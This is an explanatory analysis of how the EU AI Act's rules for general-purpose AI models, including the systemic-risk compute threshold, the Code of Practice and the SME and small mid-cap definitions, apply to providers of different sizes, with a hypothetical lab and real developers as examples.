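# How the EU's general-purpose AI rules adjust to the size of the provider

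## The EU rules for general-purpose AI models and two kinds of proportionality

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it covers AI systems, the finished products that people and organisations use. Chapter V covers the general-purpose models on which many of those products are built, including large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and those of the French company Mistral. The chapter was not in the European Commission's 2021 proposal, but the Council and the Parliament added it during the negotiations, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) recounts. A second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026.

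Chapter V and its accompanying Code of Practice adjust a company's duties according to how dangerous its model is and how large the company is.

### Duties of providers

Article 3(63), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently carry out many distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before any release.

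"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission has published guidelines with a rule of thumb. According to its *General FAQ* on those guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Developers typically use about 10^23 of them to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large dataset. The rules may still exclude a narrow model above this threshold or cover a broad one below it.

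The duties apply to the provider, which is the person or company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. The provider can be located anywhere. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training, and then it has to document only what it changed.

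Article 53 puts four duties on every provider. In the consolidated text published as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they are as follows:

- keep technical documentation of how the provider trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
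- maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on the AI Office's template.

Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, and makes the weights and main technical information public, is exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. No part of Article 53 varies with the provider's headcount or revenue.

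The Act applies stricter rules to what it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Their providers lose the open-source exemption and must also meet the requirements of Article 55. They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

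### The 10^25 FLOP presumption

A model enters the stricter class under Article 51 if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission interprets as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, a hundred times the figure in the rule of thumb for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

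Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will do so. The provider may attach arguments that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. These arguments must concern the model, so a small staff or low revenue is not a ground for rebuttal. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision.

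Computation is a rough proxy for danger, and a threshold based on it dates quickly. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models already in the systemic-risk class in July 2025. Article 51(3) therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. It would do so by delegated act, which it adopts itself without reopening the Act.

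The Commission has considered changing the threshold for more than a year. It planned to brief national governments in September 2025, and France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later the Commission had still not committed to an update, although Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the coming months, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Osborne Clarke's text, last updated on 30 July 2026, still gives the original figure of 10^25. No later delegated act has come to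 light, so this remains the working figure.

France and Germany want to change a rule based on risk for reasons that concern the size of providers. A higher threshold would help local firms by taking their models out of the stricter class, but it would do the same for any large company whose model fell between the old and new thresholds. It would also remove the stricter duties altogether, whereas a rule based on size might only have made them cheaper to meet.

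### The legal status of the Code

Articles 53 and 55 give little detail on method. A duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" could mean a few days of testing or a permanent department. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission released on 10 July 2025, supplies the detail in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third is by far the longest and applies only to systemic-risk models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory to that chapter writes a Framework explaining how it assesses risks and decides whether they are acceptable. It then sends the AI Office a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards. Providers without a systemic-risk model can limit their commitments to what Article 53 covers.

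Signing a code of practice is voluntary. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow a provider to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. A provider that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means" and persuade the Commission that they are adequate. Signing therefore offers a known route with less to argue about at the start, which may help a company without a large legal department a good deal.

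Under Recital 41 of the Omnibus, codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators need not assume that a provider who follows the Code complies with the Act (official text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Many readers of the Code supposed that it had more legal effect, and CSET described it as carrying a "presumption of conformity". Only harmonised standards grant that presumption, and according to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models as of October 2026. Copyright law also applies in full to signatories, even those that follow the Code's copyright chapter to the letter.

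The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity across the Union, a step that CSET still expected in 2025. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, and recital 41 cites Article 54(2) where it evidently means 55(2), but it is clear enough that the drafters intended to let providers rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate.

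The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented every commitment. That period ended on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

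### Proportionality to risk and to size

Proportionality is a general principle of EU law that binds the institutions whether or not a given statute mentions it. A measure that burdens someone must be suitable for achieving a legitimate aim and necessary, meaning that no less burdensome measure would achieve the aim equally well. The burden must also not be excessive in relation to the aim. The Court of Justice stated the test in roughly this form in *Fedesa* (1990), a case about a ban on hormones in livestock farming. It added that where the legislature has wide discretion, the Court will annul a measure only if it is manifestly inappropriate.

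A provider's size can matter under this test, because the same evaluation is a greater burden for a company of 50 people than for one of 50,000. But the test always weighs the cost against the aim. A small company that objects to a safety evaluation would have to point to a cheaper one that protects the public equally well, or show that the expense is out of all proportion to the harm it might prevent, which becomes harder as the possible harm gets worse.

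Lawyers also use the principle of proportionality to interpret existing rules. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies it to the Code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The paper pairs proportionality with *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be read in a way that gives it practical effect. This matters for small providers because *effet utile* is an obstacle to any reading so lenient that the commitment has no practical effect.

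Besides the general principle of proportionality, the Act has two kinds of more specific provisions. Some apply risk-based proportionality, which means that duties increase with the probability and severity of the harm a model could cause. Others apply size-based proportionality, which means lighter duties for providers with less staff, money and capacity.

The main provision on risk is Article 56(2)(d), which covers what codes of practice should contain on assessing and managing systemic risks. The measures, procedures and accompanying documentation "shall be proportionate to the risks, take into consideration their severity and probability". This matches Article 3(2), which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Article 56(2)(d) does not mention the provider's size, so under this provision alone a measure may be lighter only because the risk is smaller.

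Size appears three paragraphs later, in Article 56(5), which covers how signatories report to the AI Office on carrying out their commitments. Key performance indicators, which measure signatories' progress, and the commitments to report "shall reflect differences in size and capacity". The wording is mandatory, but it applies only to reporting and the measurement of progress, not to mitigation. It does not allow a small signatory to do less to filter dangerous material out of its training data, or to guard its model's weights less carefully. It also applies only to participants in a code, so a provider that demonstrates compliance by other means does not benefit. And a code cannot change the duty to report serious incidents, because that duty comes from Article 55 itself.

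The boundary between the two provisions is not always clear. Documentation of risk management falls under the risk provision and reporting falls under the size provision, but a Model Report is arguably both, because it records how the provider assessed and reduced the risks and is also what the provider sends to the regulator. Whether a small company may submit a less detailed Model Report depends on whether the report is treated as documentation or as reporting.

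The broadest language on size is in recital 109, part of the preamble that explains the Act's reasons. According to Future of Life Institute's *Recital 109*, compliance with the obligations of model providers should take due account of the provider's size. It should also allow "simplified ways of compliance for SMEs, including start-ups", at a cost that is not excessive. (SMEs are micro, small and medium-sized enterprises, which EU law defines by staff and financial ceilings.) The recital covers the obligations of general-purpose model providers without separating Article 53 from Article 55, so a small provider of a systemic-risk model can fairly invoke it. It would simplify how a company complies, but the company would still have to comply. The recital expressly leaves copyright law unaffected.

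Recitals also have limited legal force. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* says that they "do not bind on their own", though authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court of Justice held that no one can rely on a preamble to depart from the provisions it introduces. Recital 109 can therefore support the more lenient of two plausible readings of Article 55, but it does not allow a small company to leave out an evaluation that the article requires.

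The AI Act addresses this problem for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes certain safety components of regulated products. Article 17(2) requires a provider's quality management to be proportionate to the size of its organisation, but every provider must still respect "the degree of rigour and the level of protection" that compliance requires. A smaller provider can therefore do the work differently, provided it meets this minimum. Both requirements were in the original Act, and the Omnibus added only an express mention of SMEs, start-ups and small mid-cap enterprises, the size class above SMEs. Chapter V has no equivalent provision. The Omnibus amended only Article 56(6) in that chapter and added no rule for ranking its provisions on risk and on size.

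For most companies, the difference between the two kinds of proportionality has no consequences, because a small provider usually has a model well below the threshold and both kinds favour light duties. They conflict for an invented company, the example lab, which has 120 staff, a turnover of €10 million and a balance sheet of €800 million. It has used 2×10^26 FLOP to train an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. If the lab is independent of any larger company, its headcount and turnover make it an SME, and recital 109 favours simpler and cheaper compliance. But its training run used 20 times the compute that triggers the presumption of high-impact capabilities. Unless the lab rebuts that presumption, it must meet every duty in Article 55, and its open licence does not exempt it from any of them.

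## Which providers count as small

The example lab's claim to simpler compliance depends on a definition the European Commission wrote in 2003, mainly so that EU and national support schemes would target the same companies. Recommendation 2003/361/EC defines SMEs, and Recommendation (EU) 2025/1099 defines small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs), the next size class up. Neither recommendation is binding on its own, but the Digital Omnibus on AI added both definitions to Article 3 of the AI Act.

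### The SME test

Under the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003), an SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet total of at most €43 million. The article containing this definition joins the two financial ceilings with "and/or", but a company has to meet only one of them. Recital 4 makes headcount the main criterion, which every company must meet, and allows for "the possibility of either of these two criteria being exceeded". The Commission allowed this because wholesalers and retailers have high turnover for their size, so a turnover ceiling alone would have excluded many small ones.

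To qualify for any size class, a company must meet the staff ceiling in that class's row and at least one of the two financial ceilings.

| Class | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | fewer than 10 | up to €2 million | up to €2 million |
| Small | fewer than 50 | up to €10 million | up to €10 million |
| Medium-sized | fewer than 250 | up to €50 million | up to €43 million |
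| SMC | fewer than 750 | up to €150 million | up to €129 million |

The figures come from the provider's latest approved annual accounts, and turnover excludes VAT. Each person who works full-time for the whole year counts as one member of staff, and part-time and seasonal workers count as fractions. The count includes owner-managers but not apprentices. A new company without approved accounts estimates its figures in good faith.

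A company's own accounts settle the matter only if it is autonomous. The Commission wanted to keep out groups whose economic power exceeds that of a genuine SME, so the test adds in the figures of certain owners and subsidiaries:

- If another enterprise holds at least 25% of the company's capital or voting rights but does not control it, the two are partner enterprises. The company adds a share of the partner's staff, turnover and balance sheet in proportion to the holding.
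- If one enterprise controls the other, they are linked, and the company adds all of the other's figures. Control can come from a majority of the votes, the right to appoint most of the board, a shareholder agreement, or a contract that gives dominant influence.

Both rules apply in either direction, so a large subsidiary counts towards a company's size, as a large parent does. A 24% stake adds nothing, even if several unrelated investors each hold one.

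A company can stay autonomous even if a venture capital company holds 25% or more of it, because the Commission wanted small firms to be able to raise equity. The same exception covers universities, non-profit research centres, institutional investors and public investment corporations. It also covers business angels, individuals who regularly invest venture capital, if together they put less than €1.25 million into the company. The exception does not extend to control, so a venture fund with a majority of the votes is a linked enterprise, and through it the company is also linked to the other businesses the fund controls.

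A company is not an SME if public bodies control 25% or more of it, unless those bodies are among the excepted investors. A model developer owned by a government ministry would not qualify as an SME, even if it had only ten employees.

A company that exceeds a ceiling keeps its status until it has done so for two consecutive accounting periods, so it does not switch back and forth between classes because of one unusual year. In practice, the Commission does not apply this rule to a company that leaves the class because a larger one has bought it.

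### The SMC test

The SMC ceilings are exactly three times those for a medium-sized enterprise. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) excludes SMEs and requires fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. This time the text joins the two financial ceilings with a plain "or". Recital 11, which Europalov's *Kommisjonsrekommandasjon (EU) 2025/1099 av 21. mai 2025 om definisjonen av små midcap-bedrifter* (2025) reproduces in English, adds that a company is disqualified on financial grounds only if it exceeds both.

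The 25% threshold, the rule on public bodies and the two-year rule carry over from the SME test. The rules on investors are more generous. Business angels can invest up to €5 million, and the list of exceptions includes private equity funds as well as venture capital. More important, an investment fund that controls a company does not count as linked to it if the two keep separate accounts and the fund has a predefined plan to sell its stake. The fund's other companies are not counted either.

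Suppose a private equity fund controls a lab with 100 staff. The SME test includes the fund's other businesses, which may push the lab over 250 staff. The SMC test leaves them out, so the lab can qualify as an SMC on its own figures. This is odd because the lab is smaller than most of the companies the SMC class was meant for.

A pending EU package would add a second, wider SMC definition to other laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026) sets the ceilings at 1,000 staff and either €200 million in turnover or a balance sheet of €172 million. The Parliament adopted the package in November 2026, but the Council still had to adopt it formally, according to the European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026). The package does not amend the AI Act, so a developer with 800 staff may soon count as an SMC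 under the GDPR's record-keeping rules but as a large company under the AI Act's model documentation rules.

### The definitions in Article 3

The original AI Act gave SMEs relief in several places without defining them in Article 3. Recital 6 of the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), explains the new definitions and the extension of relief to SMCs. It argues that SMCs grow faster than SMEs and are more innovative and digitised, yet face similar difficulties with administrative burden. Without the extension, a company that outgrew the SME category would face the rules for large enterprises all at once. The recital limits the extension to cases "where appropriate" and states that the Act's level of protection must be maintained.

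There is some evidence for the worry about a sudden jump when firms outgrow SME status. According to the Council of the EU, about 20% of small mid-caps had been SMEs three years earlier. But the argument is about growing companies in general and has no particular bearing on a company whose model became dangerous faster than its workforce grew.

Read literally, the Act's definitions could let a subsidiary of a large technology company count only its own staff. The new text, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, defines an SME by reference to Article 2 of the annex to the 2003 recommendation, and an SMC by reference to point 2 of the 2025 annex. Those provisions set the ceilings, but the rules on partner and linked enterprises are in later provisions, which the Act does not cite.

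The ownership rules probably apply even though the citation is only to Article 2 of the 2003 annex. Recital 6 refers to the definition in each annex as a whole, and the ownership rules exist to determine whose staff and money count towards the ceilings. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, also cites only Article 2, yet it expressly excludes the rule on public ownership in Article 3(4). That exclusion would be unnecessary if citing Article 2 alone left out Article 3. On the other side, the Omnibus IV compromise expressly requires companies to calculate their figures under the remaining points of the annex, which shows that drafters can spell this out when they want to. A court would very likely apply the ownership rules anyway, because otherwise any large group could obtain SME treatment by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

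The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) had already used the new category in July 2025, seven weeks after the Commission adopted its SMC recommendation and a year before the term entered the AI Act. Recital (h) of the Safety and Security chapter provides for simplified compliance by "SMEs and SMCs, including startups". The chapter's glossary defines neither abbreviation, but where the chapter uses a term defined in Article 3 of the Act, the Act's definition applies and prevails over any other. The Article 3 definitions have therefore governed recital (h) since 27 July 2026. Little changes in practice, because anyone interpreting "SMC" in 2025 would have turned to the same recommendation.

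The Act does not define "start-up" and always includes start-ups in a larger group, as in "SMEs, including start-ups". In March 2026, the European Commission (2026) recommended definitions of innovative startups and scaleups, separate from its size classes, but Article 3 does not refer to those definitions. A young company that exceeds the SME and SMC ceilings therefore gets no benefit under the Act from being a start-up.

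### The example lab under the test

The example lab has several owners, none of which holds 25% or more, and the lab has no large subsidiaries, so only its own accounts count when measuring its size.

The lab has 120 staff, below the ceiling of 250, and a turnover of €10 million, below the ceiling of €50 million. Its balance sheet of €800 million exceeds the ceiling of €43 million, but a company may exceed one of the two financial ceilings and still be an SME. The lab therefore counts as an SME, specifically a medium-sized enterprise, because it has too many staff to be a small one.

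The either-or rule that helps the lab was designed for companies such as wholesalers, which have large sales and few assets. The 2003 text applies it equally to an AI developer that has large assets because it has raised money but has not yet sold much. The cash and chips that the lab owns appear on its balance sheet, but they cannot affect its class while its turnover stays below the ceiling.

Other signs of a developer's strength do not affect its size class. The test uses a lab's accounts, so a valuation of many billions from investors does not count. Rented computing power is an expense, so spending hundreds of millions on cloud servers does not increase a lab's turnover. Depending on one cloud company does not make the two companies linked unless the contract gives the cloud company dominant influence. The model's capabilities and number of users do not matter either, although Annex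 XIII of the AI Act lists both among the criteria for designating a systemic-risk model.

Headcount, the main criterion, is also becoming a weaker measure of what a developer can do. Software agents that write code and run experiments do not count as staff, so a lab that relies heavily on them could do the work of a much larger company and still be an SME.

Growth would change the lab's class slowly. If its turnover rose to €60 million and stayed there, it would stop being an SME and become an SMC after two accounting periods over both SME financial ceilings. If it kept its staff below 750, it could remain an SMC until its turnover had exceeded €150 million, fifteen times today's figure, for two periods.

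A new shareholder could change the lab's size status much faster. If an ordinary company bought 25% of the lab, the lab would have to add a quarter of that company's staff to its own 120. A buyer with 520 employees would bring the total to 250 and end the lab's SME status. One with 2,520 employees would bring it to 750, which is too many even for an SMC. A venture capital company could buy the same stake without affecting the lab's status.

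### Real developers

Private AI companies seldom publish everything the test requires, so the classifications below rely on company statements and press reports. Some of the figures are more than a year old.

Mistral AI, based in Paris, is the best-known European candidate, but it is outgrowing the SME class. It had around 350 staff in the autumn of 2025, according to press reports, up from well under 250 at the end of 2024. In February 2026 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said annualised revenue was above $400 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier. The €1.7 billion it raised in September 2025 put it far above every balance-sheet ceiling. The largest investor in that round, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, acquired about 11% of Mistral, too small a stake to make ASML a partner enterprise.

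Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, whereas the test uses turnover over a full accounting year. If 2025 was the first year in which Mistral exceeded the ceilings, the two-year rule keeps it an SME until it closes its accounts for 2026. Mistral may therefore still legally be an SME in December 2026, despite its valuation of €11.7 billion, but it is unlikely to remain one for long. Whether it then becomes an SMC or a large enterprise depends on its turnover in 2025 and 2026, and on how the two-year rule applies to a company that passes through a class in a single year.

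**DeepSeek**, the Chinese developer of the V3 and R1 models, had between 150 and 200 staff, according to press reports in early 2025. It does not publish its revenue. With that headcount, it appears to qualify as an SME if either its turnover or its balance sheet is under the ceiling. But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded the hedge fund manager High-Flyer, which paid for DeepSeek's early work.

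Many accounts describe High-Flyer as DeepSeek's owner. If it holds a majority of the votes, the two companies are linked, and all of High-Flyer's staff and turnover count toward DeepSeek's size. DeepSeek, with 160 employees of its own, would then no longer be an SME if High-Flyer had at least 90. Chinese company records reported in early 2025 suggest instead that Liang controls DeepSeek himself, through other entities. Under the rule on natural persons, two companies controlled by one person are linked only if they work in the same market or in markets directly upstream or downstream. Managing investments and developing language models are different markets, but High-Flyer built computing clusters that DeepSeek used for training, and computing power is an upstream input. This is a decent argument for a link, but it isn't conclusive because High-Flyer's business is investing, not selling computing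 power.

Even if DeepSeek counts as linked to High-Flyer, it would not necessarily be large, because the billions that High-Flyer manages belong to its clients and mostly sit outside its own balance sheet. The combined group could be a small mid-cap (SMC), or it could exceed both financial ceilings for an SMC in a year of large performance fees. Determining which would require the accounts of both companies.

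**Moonshot AI**, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, shows the effect of an owner more clearly. It had roughly 300 staff in late 2025, so by itself it would be too large for an SME but could be an SMC. However, Alibaba's accounts for the year to March 2024 reported a stake of about 36% in Moonshot. Alibaba had more than 120,000 employees a year later, and counting 36% of them adds over 43,000 to Moonshot's headcount, which makes it a large enterprise. Later funding rounds may have diluted the stake, and if it has fallen below 25%, none of Alibaba's employees count.

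Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is an extreme case of a small company with a high valuation. Investors valued it at about $32 billion in April 2025, when it had some 20 employees and no product to sell. On those figures it was a small enterprise, one size class below the example lab, unless an investor's staff and finances had to be added to its own. It had not placed a model on the EU market, so it had no provider duties to simplify.

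### Companies outside the EU

Three of these four developers are based mainly outside the EU, but this does not appear to disqualify them. The 2003 recommendation covers "any entity engaged in an economic activity, irrespective of its legal form", and the SMC recommendation uses the same words. Neither requires a seat in the EU, and Article 3 of the AI Act adds no such condition.

The legislature wrote an explicit restriction into the provision when it wanted to favour European firms. Article 62 gives SMEs priority access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments for testing AI, only if they have a registered office or branch in the Union. The provisions on general-purpose models have no equivalent wording. A recital cannot add a condition that the article lacks, so the reference in Recital 6 of the Omnibus to the importance of SMCs to "the Union's economy" is not enough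 to support a narrower reading.

Proving a provider's size may be the larger obstacle. Both recommendations let a company declare its own status, subject to checks under national or EU rules. A company whose ownership is too dispersed for it to tell exactly who owns it may declare in good faith that no single enterprise or linked group owns 25%. The AI Office would have to get the figures from the provider or its owners to check a declaration by a foreign developer with private accounts and several layers of holding companies.

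## Simplified duties for models without systemic risk

SME status changes little for the provider of a general-purpose model without systemic risk. The Commission's template for the training summary lets an SME list fewer websites, and the Code's Copyright chapter makes some allowance for size. Otherwise, Article 53 applies equally to a company of ten people and to Google. Small developers get more help from rules that don't depend on size, such as the open-source exemption.

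Suppose the example lab, whose model is in the stricter class, also releases a smaller one trained with 6×10^24 FLOP. That is below the 10^25 threshold, so the lab owes only the ordinary duties for the smaller model unless the Commission designates it as having systemic risk.

### Technical documentation and information for downstream providers

The Code covers the first two duties with a single document, the Model Documentation Form. Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani (2025), the chair and vice-chair of the Transparency chapter, include the form as an appendix to that chapter. Signatories may use it or record the same information in another way. The form covers the model's properties, distribution and licence, intended uses, training process, training data, computing resources and energy consumption. Crosses beside each item show which of the AI Office, national authorities and downstream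 providers (companies that build the model into their own AI systems) may receive it.

The AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers get different levels of detail. The AI Office can ask for the exact number of parameters, while the other two get a range, such as 5 to 15 billion. For training compute, the AI Office gets a figure to two significant digits, national authorities get the order of magnitude, and downstream providers get nothing. Downstream providers receive what they need to use the model, including its intended uses, the hardware and software it requires, and how the provider cleaned the training data.

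The form is fairly short. Its recommended lengths add up to about 3,000 words, including 20 on the model's architecture and 400 on the main stages of training. A small company that kept good records could write this in a few days, but one that has to reconstruct how it filtered its data months later will need longer. A lab that rents its computers may enter "N/A" for training energy if the cloud company withholds the information needed for an estimate.

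The deadlines are the same for every signatory. The documentation must be complete when the model goes on the market, and the provider must keep old versions for ten years after that date. Downstream providers receive their part of the documentation without having to ask. If they need more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the model provider must reply within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The AI Office has to request its part, stating a legal basis and a purpose, and may ask only for items it strictly needs. According to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and expected providers to have drafted their documentation by then.

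The Transparency chapter sets no lighter duties for SMEs. Its recitals mention proportionality once, in relation to companies that modify someone else's model. The Act provides for a simplified documentation form for small companies, but the form is for high-risk AI systems, not models. An SME guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a Future of Life Institute website, reported that the Code's second draft had separate performance indicators for SMEs. The final chapter has no performance indicators, so the size rule in Article 56(5) has little to apply to in this chapter.

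### Copyright policy

Recital (d) of the Copyright chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), covers only commitments "that require proportionate measures". These should be proportionate to the size of providers, with due account of the interests of SMEs and start-ups. The March 2025 draft, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), was more generous, as compliance with every copyright commitment was to be proportionate to providers' "size and capacities".

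Only one commitment in the final chapter expressly calls for proportionate measures. It requires signatories to adopt "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing training material. A small provider could reasonably argue that an off-the-shelf filter for copied passages is enough, while a large one might have to build and test its own. The case is weaker for extending the recital to the commitment to take "appropriate measures" to inform rights holders about crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically.

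The other commitments are fixed. Every signatory has to:

- set out its policy in a single document and make someone responsible for it;
- keep its crawlers from getting around paywalls and away from sites that authorities recognise as persistent infringers;
- obey robots.txt, the file in which a website states which pages crawlers may not visit, and other widely adopted opt-out signals;
- name a contact point for rights holders and deal with their complaints.

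Some of these duties became stricter during drafting. Under the March draft, signatories only had to make "reasonable efforts" to avoid piracy sites, which would have given a small company some room, but the final text commits them to exclude those sites. However, the drafters also deleted a measure that would have required signatories to make reasonable efforts to find out whether data they obtained from others had been crawled in compliance with robots.txt. The deletion helps small developers in particular, because many of them train on datasets compiled by others, although copyright law still applies to that data.

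### The public summary of training content

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the only numerical concession to SMEs. Every provider must use the template, which has three parts: general information about the model and its data, a list of data sources, and a description of how the provider handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as six pages long.

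Most of the answers are brief, whatever the provider's size. For text, the provider ticks one of three ranges: under a billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), one billion to ten trillion, or more than ten trillion. It names a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. For data licensed from rights holders, it states only whether the data is text, images, audio or video.

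The concession applies to websites that the provider crawled or had crawled on its behalf. An ordinary provider lists the top 10% of all domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. An SME lists the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower, as the European Commission confirms in its FAQ.

Suppose the example lab crawled 200,000 domains for its smaller model. A large company would have to list 20,000 of them. Five per cent would be 10,000, but the lab is an SME, so it can stop at 1,000. The gap widens as the crawl grows:

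| Domains crawled | Other providers list | SMEs list |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 800 | 400 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 200,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 200,000 | 1,000 |

This saves the lab little work, because it has to rank its domains either way and can publish the list as a downloadable file. It mainly lets the lab reveal less. A newspaper whose site ranked 5,000th would appear on a large company's list but not on the lab's. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain.

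Small mid-caps (SMCs) do not benefit because the template mentions only SMEs and start-ups, and the Omnibus did not change it. If the lab grew into an SMC and repeated the same crawl for a new model, its list would grow from 1,000 names to 20,000. The Omnibus was supposed to reduce this kind of jump, although a longer file adds little burden.

The SME rule does not depend on the model's risk either. An earlier version, which the AI Office (2025) presented in January 2025, made an exception for certain models. The final template has no exception, so the lab may also use the short list for its model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP.

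A small developer that does not crawl the web gains nothing from the rule. Snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, count as public datasets, so a developer that trains on them must name the archive but need not list domains.

The remaining requirements are the same for providers of all sizes. The provider must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the market, on its website and wherever it distributes the model. If further training on new data affects the summary, the provider must update it every six months, or sooner if the change is material.

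### The open-source exemption and its limits

Releasing a model as free and open source removes far more work than SME status does, because it exempts the provider from both documentation duties. Companies of any size can use this exemption. Providers still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that these duties remain because an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data.

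To qualify, a licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The provider may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate. The information the provider publishes alongside the weights must cover the model's capabilities and limitations.

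A provider loses the exemption if it makes money from access to the model. This includes charging commercial users while giving academics free access, requiring customers to buy support in order to use the model, and offering the model only through the provider's own website with a fee or paid advertising. Collecting users' personal data in return for access also counts as payment, unless the provider uses the data only to keep the model secure. The provider may still charge for optional services.

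These conditions can be awkward for a start-up that needs revenue. The example lab would not need to fill in the documentation form if it released its smaller model under a fully open licence and sold optional support, but it would if it charged businesses for a commercial licence. Size matters only for transactions between two microenterprises, each with fewer than ten staff, which the Commission treats as if no money were involved. The lab has 120 staff, so it is far too big to qualify.

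### Research and non-professional use

Recital 109 also excludes people who develop or use models for scientific research or non-professional purposes, though it encourages them to comply voluntarily. The articles have much the same effect, because a model counts as reaching the EU market only when someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", and the Act does not cover models that exist solely for scientific research and development.

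The rules therefore don't cover a student who uploads a hobby model, but they probably do cover a start-up that gives a model away to attract customers, because an activity can be commercial without involving payment. The exclusion also influenced the 10^23 FLOP rule of thumb for general-purpose models. The Commission had proposed a lower figure, but raised it after deciding that its examples of smaller models were unrepresentative because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research.

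### Companies that modify a model

Most small companies that work with general-purpose models adapt an existing one. The Commission's guidelines treat such a company as a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses a third of the compute used to train the original model.

A third of the training compute for the lab's smaller model is 2×10^24 FLOP. A ten-person firm that fine-tunes the model on legal documents with 10^21 FLOP is far below that threshold, so it has no duties as a model provider. A company that continues the training with 2.5×10^24 FLOP becomes a provider. Its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added, and its documentation covers only its changes.

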